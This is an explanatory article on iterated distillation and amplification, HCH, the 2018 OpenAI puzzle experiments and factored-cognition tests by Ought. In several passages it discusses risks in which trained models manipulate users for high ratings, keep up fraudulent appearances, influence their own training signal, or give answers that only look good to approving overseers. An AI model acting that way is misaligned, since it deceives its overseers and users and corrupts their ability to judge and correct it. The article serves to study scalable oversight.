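# Iterated distillation and amplification, and the training methods that took over its role

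## What is iterated distillation and amplification?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), also called iterated amplification, is a scheme for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it between 2014 and 2018. IDA alternates two steps. In amplification, a person works on a problem with the help of several copies of the current model, so that the team does better than one copy could alone. In distillation, a faster model learns to reproduce the team's answers. That model becomes the person's new helper, which makes the team stronger, and the cycle repeats.

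Christiano wanted IDA to train models that far exceed human ability and remain aligned, meaning that they try to do what their overseer wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment. The overseer is whoever provides the feedback in training, either a person alone or a person helped by models. Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. A painting robot that misjudges which shade of blue its owner wants can still be perfectly aligned, while one that gets the shade right in pursuit of its own ends is not. So even if IDA succeeded completely, its models could still make honest mistakes, some of them possibly serious.

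### The missing training signal

A model learns from a training signal, which is anything that marks some of its outputs as better than others. In supervised learning, the signal consists of correct answers, such as the right labels for photographs, and training adjusts the model until its answers match. Imitation learning applies the same method to behaviour by training the model to do what an expert did. Reinforcement learning works without a correct answer to copy. The model tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards. When nobody can write a formula for the reward, people rate or compare a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements and score all other outputs.

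All of this assumes that someone, or some program, can tell good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that judgment can come from. A few lines of code can check who won a game of Go. A person watching a car can judge whether it is driving well, though no simple program can. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A large network produces far more activity than any person could take in, so a person can neither do the job nor tell by looking whether a model is doing it. A city could in principle build a transit system and see how well it works, but it would take about ten years to learn from each attempt.

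Developers in this position usually rely on a proxy, a quantity that they can measure soon and that correlates with what they want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and it applies especially to a system that searches millions of possibilities for a higher score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction. Users' reports are a fair guide to whether a product benefits society as long as nobody optimises them. A model trained hard to raise reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

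Research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided is now called scalable oversight. The problem has persisted since IDA's early years, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still treats it as an open question what developers will do once models become smarter than they are.

### Narrow and broad training

In a widely read 2018 summary of IDA, Ajeya Cotra described a trade-off to explain why developers might not simply train models to imitate experts. She arranged training methods on a spectrum by how far they let a model stray from what people already do.

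Methods at the narrow end include imitation, reinforcement learning in which a person rewards each step for being reasonable, and inferring someone's immediate aims from their actions on the assumption that those actions were roughly sensible. At the broad end, one method gives the model occasional rewards based on eventual outcomes, and the model has to learn for itself how to achieve good ones. Another has the model infer a person's deepest long-term values from their behaviour, using a theory of human psychology and irrationality.

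In Cotra's running example, a model could become a far better personal assistant than any human if someone could specify exactly what good assistance is, but nobody can. Broad training would therefore use an approximation, and Cotra worries that even an almost correct one can have a disastrous optimum. A model that copies a skilled human assistant is much less likely to do anything bizarre, since it stays within the range of human behaviour. Copying reduces the risk of misalignment, though Cotra adds that it does not eliminate it, and it also limits the model to human ability.

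The boundary between narrow and broad can be slippery, as a little algebra shows. Let V(s) be a person's rating of how good a situation s looks. A natural reward for a single step, from situation s₀ to situation s₁, is the improvement V(s₁) − V(s₀). Over T steps the intermediate terms cancel and the total reward comes to

V(s_T) − V(s₀),

which depends only on where things end up. A model that plans far ahead to maximise this total is back to chasing a good-looking outcome, and might even create a problem in order to win credit for solving it. Step-by-step reward is narrow only if the model optimises over a short horizon, or if the person judges the step itself instead of its visible results.

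IDA tries to avoid the trade-off by keeping the training narrow and making the overseer that the model imitates more capable each round. The model always learns from what the overseer can already do.

### One round after another

Write H for the person and A[n] for the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) stands for the whole slow team: H, many copies of A[n], and aids such as a notebook. Distill(team) stands for the training that produces a fast model with the team's behaviour. The scheme then fits in a few lines:

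```
IDA(H):
    A = a randomly initialised model
    repeat:
        team = Amplify(H, A)     # H works with many copies of A
        A = Distill(team)        # a fast model learns the team's output
```

A random model can't help H, so on the first pass H effectively works alone and the loop begins as ordinary imitation of one person. Cotra starts her description just after that pass and calls the resulting model A[0].

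In her example, H is a competent human assistant and A[0] has learned to read instructions, write emails and put together a meeting schedule more or less as H would. This assumption about imitation learning was bold in 2018 but is much milder now. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs fast and H can have as many copies as the computers allow. H asks one copy to find a time for the client's weekly team meeting, another to order the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, then reads the results and decides what to do. Managers who delegate to human staff in this way get far more done in a day than they could alone. H and the copies together are slower and more expensive than A[0] alone, but they make better decisions.

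A[1] now learns to produce those decisions directly. It should give at once what took H and a dozen helpers an afternoon. H then replaces the old helpers with copies of A[1] and can attempt tasks that were previously out of reach. A[2] learns from the new team's decisions, and the process repeats.

Christiano and colleagues made the procedure precise for question answering. H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and poses another subquestion, up to a fixed number k, then writes an answer to Q. The model then trains on Q and H's final answer but not on the subquestions, so it doesn't have to split a problem up the way H did and may well learn a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in separate pieces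 is often possible but inefficient.

A single round also involves only one level of splitting. Depth builds up over many rounds, because each helper has already been trained on the results of earlier ones. At first the subanswers are gibberish, and the model learns to answer only the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use the model's answers to handle questions that break down into those easy ones, and the model learns to answer these too. The model is always trained to match a team that is modestly better than itself, and a modest improvement is enough. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their output is still worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another, so in principle the method can handle tasks that have to be done in sequence.

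In IDA, the model is supposed to acquire its aim and its competence together, without anyone writing down a goal. In the transit example, one copy might estimate what a proposed design would cost, another might work out which groups of riders it would serve badly, and a third might look for risks. H then decides how much a shorter journey for one neighbourhood is worth against a higher bill for everyone. The model learns this value judgment, along with the facts, from how H combines the copies' answers. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with the usual approach, in which developers fix a reward first and then train a capable system to maximise it.

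The sequence A[0], A[1], A[2] is a simplification for analysis. Training a new model from scratch in each round would take a lot of resources, so a practical version can keep training one model while copies of it serve as H's helpers. This makes it less clear who is overseeing whom. In versions that use rewards, a model that helps produce its own training signal could learn to influence that signal in its own favour. One remedy is to use a somewhat older copy as the helper, which restores some of the separation between rounds.

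### Counting the people in the team

The growth is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that H consults exactly two copies of the current model on every question, that each new model reproduces the team's answers perfectly, and that A[0] is useless. (A rock would do.) Let T(n) be the number of people whose combined work A[n] reproduces. Each new team contains one real person and two helpers, so

T(0) = 0 and T(n + 1) = 1 + 2·T(n), which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

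A[1] imitates H working alone. A[2] imitates H with two helpers who are each as good as H, or three people in total. A[3] imitates seven people, and the number grows to 1,023 after ten rounds and 1,048,575 after twenty. With ten helpers per question instead of two, it is more than a billion after ten rounds.

The human effort grows much more slowly. A hierarchy of 1,023 people would need 1,023 sessions to answer one question. In IDA, each training example takes one session of H's time and two calls to a model, in every round. If each round needed 1,000 examples, ten rounds would use 10,000 human sessions, while the full hierarchy would need 1,023,000 to answer 1,000 questions by hand. Once trained, A[10] answers a question in a single call, without a person or helpers.

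The count of 1,023 people is optimistic in two ways. It assumes perfect imitation, but any real model loses something in every round, and a single network may be unable to hold what a thousand people could work out together. It also measures the team's size, not the quality of its work. The people are arranged in a tree, each with one small question and two answers from below, and none of them studies the whole problem. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking can be done this way, and whether it is true is an empirical question.

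If the rounds continued forever and the imitation stayed perfect, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine to consult. So the person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. No one could build HCH, but it serves as a target, and it lets people debate whether the ideal would be capable and well-meaning before debating how closely training could approach it.

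If everyone in the HCH tree passes their question on unchanged, the tree never ends and no one does any work. It ends only if people answer what they can and pass on questions that are in some sense smaller than the one they received. Without such a rule, the definition of HCH has many solutions, and some are undesirable. For example, every copy of the person could give the same "universal answer", because that answer persuades whoever reads it to repeat it. When Christiano introduced HCH in 2016, he thought it was the best precise definition available of a person's considered judgment, but he listed many problems with it. One was that a more guarded person makes the system safer but less capable.

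### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, the AI company DeepMind used a loop with this structure to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go starting from random play, without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it worked. A neural network looks at the board and gives two outputs: a set of probabilities p over the possible moves, and an estimate v of the current player's chances of winning. Before each move the program runs a tree search, 1,600 simulated lines of play, in which p picks out the moves worth exploring and v evaluates the positions they lead to. The search returns new move probabilities π, and these usually favour much stronger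 moves than p did. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result. The logarithmic term pulls the move choice it makes before searching towards the one it reaches after searching, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The improved network then guides a better search in the next games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the effect as a small gain in each iteration, repeated over millions of games.

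In AlphaGo Zero, the search amplifies the network, and training distills the search back into the network. Christiano (2017) drew this parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the day after DeepMind announced the program, and called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy. He described the search as playing games out to see who wins, but as Silver and Hassabis point out, AlphaGo Zero doesn't use such "rollouts" and relies on the network's own evaluation. The parallel holds despite this error. Training a model to imitate a search that itself uses the model is called expert iteration.

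The Go results also suggest how much distillation can lose. After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The same network without search, playing the move it rated most likely, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. The distilled network alone was therefore over 2,000 points weaker than the slower combination of network and search, which was the version that beat everyone. The loop can still work despite this gap, because it needs only that the team stays ahead of the model. But the gap is a reason not to assume that the fast model at the end will be nearly as good as the team it learned from.

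The parallel breaks down at z, the result of the game. However badly two programs play Go, the rules determine a winner, and that external result corrects the network's misjudgments of its own position during training. Christiano and colleagues name the lack of such an external objective in IDA as the key difference between their method and expert iteration. In the discussion under Christiano's 2017 post, one respondent accepts that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" for this reason and more likely to be stable. IDA's closest substitute is the set of questions that H can answer without help, which ground the bottom of the tree. Higher up, if H combines good subanswers into a bad answer, the next model learns the bad answer, and there is no final score to reveal the mistake.

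The amplifier also differs. Tree search is a fixed algorithm, and it is easy to explain why looking further ahead improves a move, whereas in IDA a person decides case by case what to delegate and how to interpret the replies. Christiano did not want to use tree search in the real world anyway, because he thought a search that optimizes hard for a simple goal would not preserve alignment. He hoped for amplifiers closer to "think longer," in which a system that already means well might become both smarter and better aligned with more time to reflect.

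### The argument by induction

The argument that IDA produces aligned models is structured like a mathematical induction, but nobody has turned it into a proof.

- H is aligned with H.
- If a team is aligned, the model distilled from it is aligned.
- If A[n] is aligned, the team Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned.

Together these carry alignment from the person to the first model, from that model to the team that uses it, and so on for any number of rounds. The judge of A[n + 1] is always a team that includes many copies of A[n], so a person never has to judge a system beyond their abilities unaided. The hope is that such a team is at least as capable as one slightly better model.

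A similar argument applies to ability. If amplification adds a to the model's ability and distillation loses d, each round gains a − d, and progress continues as long as a exceeds d. Ability does not really fit on a single scale, so this is only a rough picture, but it shows how the loop could stall. At some level, H might run out of ways to make many copies of the model more useful than one.

Cotra stated three conditions for this to work. First, distillation must robustly preserve alignment. Given an aligned overseer, there must be training methods narrow enough to produce a much faster model that acts as the overseer would have acted, without losing anything important that the overseer values or acquiring aims of its own. Second, amplification must also robustly preserve alignment, so there must be a way to call an aligned model many times without introducing a purpose that none of the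 copies had. Third, some people must be able to amplify themselves without limit. Cotra supposes that there is a threshold of general ability above which a person with unlimited time, memory and equally capable assistants could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve, and that at least some human experts are above it.

She thought these conditions were necessary but probably not sufficient, since no one had yet specified how to carry out either the distillation or the amplification step. Critics object most strongly to the conditions about alignment, because aligned parts can combine into a system that does harm, and a fault that is rare in one round may become likely over many.

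Cotra's version of the condition about people is very strong. Christiano and colleagues assume only that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. Their evidence is that organisations regularly outperform individuals, even though employees have careers and personal conflicts to deal with and the copies would not. This makes it believable that a single step of amplification would work, but it does not show that repeating the step would keep producing improvements indefinitely. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) is by a critic who has always doubted that the scheme could produce capable enough models, and who expects models built this way to be too weak to play an important role in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

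Christiano also wanted the result to be competitive, meaning roughly as capable and as cheap as the best model that someone else could train without regard to safety. The final model should be cheap enough to run, because it is an ordinary neural network trained in an unusual way. It is much less clear whether the training would be cheap enough.

### Distillation by imitation and by reward

Distillation can train the new model by imitation or by reward, and much of the early confusion about IDA came from not distinguishing the two. For the assistant's emails, imitation means that H and the helpers write the replies and the new model learns to write them the same way. With reward, the new model drafts the replies, H and the helpers score them, and training favours whatever scores well. Later writers call these imitative amplification and approval-based amplification.

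Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model trained with reward can discover answers that the team would never have written but can recognise as good. A model trained to imitate the team can surpass it only in speed. With reward, the 1,023 in the worked example becomes the number of judges, and the trained model may outperform any of them.

A model trained to imitate the team has no incentive to fool them, but one trained for their approval will learn to give whatever answers earn it, including ones that only look good. IDA was meant to avoid this danger. The induction for imitation assumes that a good copy of something aligned is also aligned, while the induction for reward needs the much stronger assumption that the team's judgment remains reliable even as training pushes the model to exploit its weaknesses. When Cotra's summary appeared, one reader raised this objection,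 calling the imitation version safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for separate names.

Christiano never abandoned the reward-based version of distillation. In the 2018 paper, he and his colleagues trained their model by imitation, using supervised learning, but they listed this as a simplification. In many important applications, they expected to learn a reward function from the team and train the model to maximise it. Christiano has since called maximising the overseer's approval his preferred approach to distillation.

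### Origins

Christiano described the central idea in a blog post in December 2014. He argued that a weak overseer can supervise a slightly smarter agent by thinking for a long time, and that this agent can then help to supervise the next. He defined HCH in January 2016. In March 2017 he combined amplification with reward learning and with methods for making models behave well in unfamiliar situations, and put the chance that this strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art reinforcement learners at "perhaps as high as 50%". He compared the scheme with AlphaGo Zero that October, and Cotra's summary gave the clearest short statement of it the year after. When Christiano gathered his posts into a series in November 2018, he introduced IDA as a research programme and said it was not a worked-out solution. By then it had been tested in one set of experiments, which he ran with Buck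 Shlegeris and Dario Amodei on small algorithmic puzzles, using a short program in place of the person.

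## What did OpenAI's 2018 experiments show?

Christiano and colleagues published their experiments in October 2018, when Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI. They needed to test whether the training loop would work at all, because a model that learns from answers it helped to produce has a target that changes whenever the model does, and IDA has no final score to correct them if both go wrong. They chose puzzles with known solutions, hid the solutions from one model, and compared it with another model that was given them. According to *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, the goal was only to match ordinary supervised learning while using less information.

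In every experiment, H was a hand-written algorithm for splitting one kind of puzzle, and no human took part. OpenAI's announcement described the idea as being in its "very early stages" and said that using a real person would introduce complications, which OpenAI planned to address later.

### Four processes at once

The experiments used the practical version of the loop, with a single model, X, in place of the series A[0], A[1], A[2].

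In the basic loop H takes part in every training example. That would be hopeless with a person in the role, since a neural network may need millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a second model, H′, that learns to do H's job. Four processes then run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system stores a transcript of every subquestion, reply and final answer.
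2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict what H does at each point, both the next subquestion and the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with copies of X. The system keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains by supervised learning to give those final answers directly.

H′ has an easier job than X because it only has to learn how to split a question and combine the replies, never to solve a whole puzzle alone. But it has to keep learning, because X's replies change as X improves, and H′ has to predict how H would respond to the new replies. When the replies are inconsistent or inconclusive, H answers with a question mark.

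Every question is about a larger body of facts, which Christiano and colleagues call the context, such as a map of which points in a network connect to which. X reads all of it, while H and H′ never do. But H can ask "primitive questions" about a single fact, such as whether a link runs from one point to another, and the correct answer comes directly from the context, not from X. Correct information about the context enters the training signal through these lookups.

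This arrangement imitates a person facing a task too big to take in. OpenAI's example is defending a computer network. A person could never read all the logs, but could split the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and could also judge whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. The arrangement also made training about ten times faster, because X could process a context once and then answer many questions about it.

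### The five puzzles

Each puzzle has a direct algorithmic solution that the experimenters pretended not to know. H could perform only one step of splitting a problem and recombining the results. The table lists the puzzles at their full size and the number of calls to H during training.

| Puzzle | Question for X | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k rounds of the same reshuffling of 64 items? | Go half the way, then half the way again | 7,000 |
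| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Look up the definition, ask for y and z, look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
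| Shortest path | How many steps does it take to get from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask how far that point is from y, add 1 | 24,000 |

Permutation powering is simple enough to do by hand. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item to exactly one place. Take eight items, the size at which training began, and suppose that σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1, while 3, 6 and 5 form a loop of their own. Write σᵏ(x) for the place where x ends up after k applications. H has two rules, one for even powers and one for odd ones:

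σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose the question is σ¹³(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H applies the odd rule:

σ¹³(1) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1)))

To find σ¹³(1), H first asks X for σ⁶(1), and a well-trained X returns 4. H then asks for σ⁶(4) and gets 7. The last step, σ(7), is a primitive question whose answer, 2, is given in the context. X then trains on the question "σ¹³(1)" and the answer "2", without the intermediate steps.

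X could give those two replies only because it had already learned sixth powers, from occasions when H split them into third powers:

σ⁶(1) = σ³(σ³(1)) = σ³(2) = 4

H can compute third powers by lookup alone, without help from X. For example, σ maps 1 to 4, 4 to 7, and 7 to 2, so σ³(1) = 2.

Without a trained model, carrying out the whole expansion would take 13 lookups for σ¹³ and 63 for σ⁶³, as many as following the arrows one at a time. Training is what makes splitting the problem save work, because H never goes more than one level down and the finished X answers in a single pass.

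The example also shows why X has to learn the small powers first. H can answer squares and cubes from the start. Powers 4 to 7 depend on X's answers for powers 2 and 3, powers 8 to 15 depend on those for 4 to 7, and so on up to powers 32 to 63. Until X has learned the sixth power, H builds its answer for the thirteenth from two unreliable answers from X.

To allow for this, the experimenters first drew one of five ranges and then a power k within it, so each range got a fifth of the training questions. If they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would have fallen in the hardest range and only about 3% would have been squares or cubes.

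### Chasing a moving target

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues plotted the accuracy of X and of the team separately for each range of powers. The team soon got squares and cubes right every time. X followed a little behind because it learns by imitating the team. Once X was reliable on squares and cubes, the team's accuracy on powers 4 to 7 rose to just below X's accuracy on squares and cubes. It was slightly lower because the team needs several correct replies from X to produce one correct answer. X then caught up on powers 4 to 7, and the next range became learnable.

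Small copying errors could have compounded badly. Suppose X copies the team correctly 99% of the time, the team needs two correct replies from X for each answer, and errors are independent. X is then right 99% of the time on squares and cubes. On the next range, the team is right 0.99² = 98% of the time, and X 97% of the time. By the fifth range, X's accuracy is 0.99³¹, or about 73%. If copying succeeds 99.9% of the time, X's accuracy on that range is 97%. X in fact stayed close to the model trained on true answers, so the real losses from level to level can't have been large.

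The experimenters also gradually increased the size of the puzzles from 8 to 64, moving up whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data, excluding question marks. Half of the contexts came from the current size and the rest were mostly smaller. X's accuracy dropped temporarily after each increase. This kind of schedule wasn't specific to IDA, since the supervised model also needed one to learn in reasonable time. The 85% rule compares X's answers with its team's, not with the correct ones, so it would still work on a task where nobody knows the answers. But it would also move X to larger puzzles if X had learned to agree with a team that was wrong.

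As a further precaution, H′ consulted an averaged copy of X when generating new training answers. The copy's weights were a running average of X's weights over about 1,000 batches of training, a technique called Polyak averaging. With the newest X as helper, one unlucky batch could make the helpers worse, and X would then train on worse answers. The averaged copy changes slowly and gives X a steadier target. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns from its own estimates, uses a slow-moving "target network" in much the same way. Early trials suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

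### Results and costs

X learned all five puzzles and was at most modestly slower to learn them than the supervised model. The test set contained only contexts that neither model had trained on, and a third of them were at the largest size.

Computation per question roughly doubled, because the system had to produce the answers as well as train on them. To produce one answer, it called X and H′ between 3 and 10 times each. X then trained on each answer about 10 times before the system discarded it, so producing an answer took about as much computation as learning from it. The experimenters kept the total training time the same by producing answers in parallel on a second machine. The increase in computation would be much larger if each answer needed a hundred calls.

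The larger difference was in how much anyone had to know in advance. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while IDA needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Even if "tens of millions" means only ten million, IDA needed over 400 times fewer calls than supervised learning needed examples for shortest path, and over 1,400 times fewer for permutation powering. Nobody could write out ten million solutions, but a person doing H's part at a minute per call could answer 24,000 calls in 400 hours.

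X needed as much data as the supervised model did. In a run of 100,000 batches, with 50 contexts per batch and 64 questions per context, the model trains on 320 million question-and-answer pairs. Each pair is used ten times, so there are 32 million different pairs, or somewhat fewer because the early contexts were smaller. H′ and the helpers generated this data, starting from a few thousand demonstrations of how to split a question.

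Christiano and colleagues expected this saving to carry over to realistic tasks, reasoning that splitting a task with X's help is strictly easier than solving it without that help. They also expected the number of calls to be much larger, because a model of a person's decisions might have to be a high-quality language model. That was a serious obstacle in 2018, but it is a much smaller one now that such models are easy to get.

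### How much the result supports

The experiments are good evidence that the loop can be stable. The training never explicitly defined a shortest path. The definition was only implicit in how H split questions and combined the replies, but X learned it almost as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

Shortest path is also the hardest case for stability, because H's full rule is partly circular. To find the first point on the way from x to y, H asks X the same question and treats the answer as a current best guess. H then gets a second candidate, either from X again or at random from x's neighbours. It rejects any candidate that is not a neighbour of x, and if both remain, it keeps the better one according to X's distance estimates. Because H passes the question to X without making it smaller, a consistent set of wrong answers might have reinforced itself. But lookups give the correct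 distances for points next to the destination, and correct distances can spread outwards from there one step at a time.

The weakness of the evidence is that H never misread a reply, got tired or split a question badly. Christiano and colleagues list this first among their simplifications and accept that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce.

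Their transit example shows how different a real task would be from the five puzzles. The full version breaks the comparison of two designs into dozens of questions, on topics as varied as interest rates, waiting times and effects on the landscape. Each puzzle, by contrast, breaks down mostly into smaller puzzles of the same kind. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that this is the structure of dynamic programming, and that the experimenters trained a new model for each puzzle. No single X therefore had to answer a broad mixture of questions.

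A broad mixture makes it harder to choose the training questions, because they have to cover what the developers care about and every subquestion that might come up while answering it. For permutations, a rule for drawing k was enough. For the transit system, the designers would have to build up a collection of questions without knowing in advance what H will ask.

The puzzles were also learnable by a single network, as the supervised model showed. Evans and colleagues give multiplication as an example where IDA would fail however well H did its part. Splitting 384 × 19 into smaller products is easy, but a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one pass, even from millions of correct examples. They add that no network can in general compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one call. But they note that an imperfect network can still be very strong, as in AlphaZero,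 the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, whose network falls well short of perfect play.

The experiments did not try distillation by reward either, so X never had anything to gain from an answer that merely looked good.

The experiments also did not test whether alignment survives from one round to the next. H was an algorithm with no values for X to pick up or lose, and accuracy was the only measure. X had no opportunity to do something competent that its overseer would not have wanted. The experiments measured the gain from amplification and the loss from distillation for ability, but not for alignment. An accurate X is equally compatible with a loop that preserves alignment and one that doesn't.

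### Later experiments with language models

OpenAI's announcement ended with plans to scale the method up to more interesting and realistic problems. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of only one paper that implemented IDA, and of no published research aimed at tasks in natural language. They sketched three extensions but were not working on any of them. In one, people would demonstrate how to split school mathematics problems into parts. Evans and colleagues suspected that people's usual methods would not give the most useful splits, so part of the project would have been to find better ones and train people to produce them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts OpenAI's 2021 project on summarising whole books as an early success on a realistic task, but notes that empirical tests of scalable oversight remain limited.

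*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) describes the language-model experiment most similar to those of 2018. Zhang and Parkes taught a model with 582 million parameters two ways to add numbers of up to six digits. In the fast way, the model gives the sum at once. In the slow way, it takes one step towards the answer, so that 141 + 123 becomes a final digit of 4 and the smaller problem 14 + 12. The slow way still worked almost perfectly on seven-digit numbers, but the fast way did not. From that point, the model produced all of its own training data. For each new length, it simplified a problem repeatedly, guessed the full sum after each simplification, took a majority vote among the guesses, and then trained to give the winning answer at once. After 22 rounds, it added 29-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy.

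This is amplification by slower thinking, followed by distillation into a fast answer. But no H kept supplying correct splits, and no lookup was guaranteed to be right. Small mistakes entered the training data and grew from round to round, an effect Zhang and Parkes call error avalanching. Performance collapsed within a few rounds without consistency checks. Adding the checks made the loop last much longer, but accumulated errors still ended it. This problem did not arise for X in 2018 because a flawless algorithm stayed in the loop to the end, so Zhang and Parkes's run is a better guide to what might happen with a fallible overseer.

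Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained small transformers without splitting problems into parts. The models trained on their own direct answers to problems that got slightly harder each round. For addition with the last digit written first, this took them from 16 digits to 100. On harder tasks, including finding the shortest route through a maze, errors accumulated until training collapsed. The remedy was to train several models separately and keep only the answers on which they agreed. Requiring three models to agree extended the routes from 9 steps to 30. In multiplication, requiring four out of five models to agree raised the accuracy of one batch of new training data from 31% to 93.3%.

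Agreement between models is a crude but evidently useful form of amplification. The result also makes the 2018 experiments harder to interpret. If a network can work up to harder versions of some algorithmic problems without anyone splitting them up, part of X's progress may have come from the same tendency to generalise slightly beyond what it has learned. The comparison with supervised learning can't separate that effect from the contribution of H's splitting.

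Other recent work keeps one half of the loop, or adds the outside check that IDA was supposed to do without. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model that receives a very long text can write code that calls the model again on parts of it. This is amplification during use, and the result doesn't need to be distilled. The paper also trains one small open model to manage such calls, which was H's job in 2018, rather than to answer without them. In *LADDER* (2025), a model writes easier variants of a hard problem and learns to solve progressively harder ones by reinforcement learning. Together with further training on variants of each test problem, this raised accuracy on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest, to 90%. These models had a dependable training signal because a computer can check an integral numerically.

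Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced open language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and described their training as IDA. Amplification there means spending more computation on an answer, through step-by-step reasoning, checking, or sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to do without the extra computation. Deep Cogito reports better benchmark scores than other open models of the same size, but doesn't compare its models with the same ones trained equally long without repeated amplification and distillation. Its description of the method also doesn't include a person splitting up tasks.

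## Can hard tasks be split into parts that helpers solve separately?

In the 2018 experiments, an algorithm did all the splitting without error. On a real task, a person has to find the parts, and helpers who see little beyond their own part have to be able to solve them. Every round of IDA depends on this, because the next model has nothing new to learn if the person and several copies of the model do no better than one copy alone.

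Christiano and colleagues argue that the splitting can be wasteful and still work, because the team needs only a small advantage over a single copy. When a person compares two transit designs with the copies' help, the copies' answers may overlap, and the exercise may take a hundred times as long as a snap judgment. But a final copy that has read the answers should judge the designs better than one that hasn't, and that difference is enough to train on.

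They add that if there were an outside measure of a good transit system, nobody would need a person to split the task. Developers could let a model search for whatever prediction method scored best. IDA uses the split in place of that measure, so a bad split changes which designs the model learns to favour, as well as slowing it down.

A small advantage is enough for one round of the loop. Reaching tasks far beyond any person requires a much stronger claim to be true, the factored cognition hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that people who each have a few minutes and little context can together solve problems that would take one well-informed person hours or years. Each person's time is limited because developers can record thousands of ten-minute samples of a person's work as training data, but not thousands of ten-year samples.

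### Ten minutes at a time

Ought, an American research non-profit, began testing the hypothesis on people in 2018, when language models were still too weak for open-ended reasoning. In its relay experiment, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website automatically confirms correct answers, so the programmers knew when to stop.

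Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, working for about 47 hours in total. They solved four of the problems. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. The relays spent an average of 70 minutes on each problem, about as long as a single person would have needed. This comparison is rough because Ought didn't also test solo players, and some participants couldn't have solved these problems alone either.

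The longest relay, with 41 players, failed at least partly because of one faulty line of code. The line stayed in the program to the end because nobody could both understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. One player later recalled needing a whole turn to read a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a job that could be done without understanding the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

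In a second series of tests, software called Mosaic enforced the splitting. A participant saw one question in its own workspace, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pose subquestions for others to answer. Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. Solving it in parts took at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long, and the groups finished only a few. Ought's researchers were confident that participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. They cautiously judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

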